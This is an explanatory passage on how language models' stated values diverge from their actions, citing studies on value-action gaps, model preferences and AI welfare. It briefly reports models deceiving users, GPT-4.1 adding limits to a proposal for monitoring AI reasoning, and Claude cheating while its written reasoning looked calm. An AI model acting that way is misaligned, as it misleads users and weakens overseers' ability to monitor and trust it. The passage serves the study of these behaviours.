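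### What a system says and what it does

A model's actions might not match its stated values. It might mislead a user after stating that it still values honesty, or keep telling the truth after stating that it sees no reason to be honest. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) reports substantial gaps of this kind in six language models. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) covers 4,941 scenarios in which models stated their values, reasoned about a situation and then wrote dialogue for it. The dialogue often failed to match the values, even after explicit reasoning. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue helped more than intervening in the reasoning.

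The new preferences that Chua and colleagues found in GPT-4.1 also appeared mostly in what it said. It acted on them only when invited to, as when it was asked to contribute to a proposal for monitoring AI reasoning and sometimes added limits on the monitoring. It still helped with tasks that it said conflicted with its preferences. A model's behavior can also change without any sign of it in what the model writes. When Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened the desperation pattern, Claude sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

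Researchers need to measure both statements and behaviour, as *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) proposes for studying AI welfare. Behaviour can also be ambiguous. *Math for AI safety* explains that, without further assumptions, nobody can work out both an agent's goals and its model of the world from behaviour alone, because many combinations of goals and world models would produce the same actions.

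A model might stop believing that the truth helps patients but continue to give honest medical advice. It may still value honesty, or it may want approval and expect someone to check its answers. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by including cases where the model has good reason to think nobody will check.
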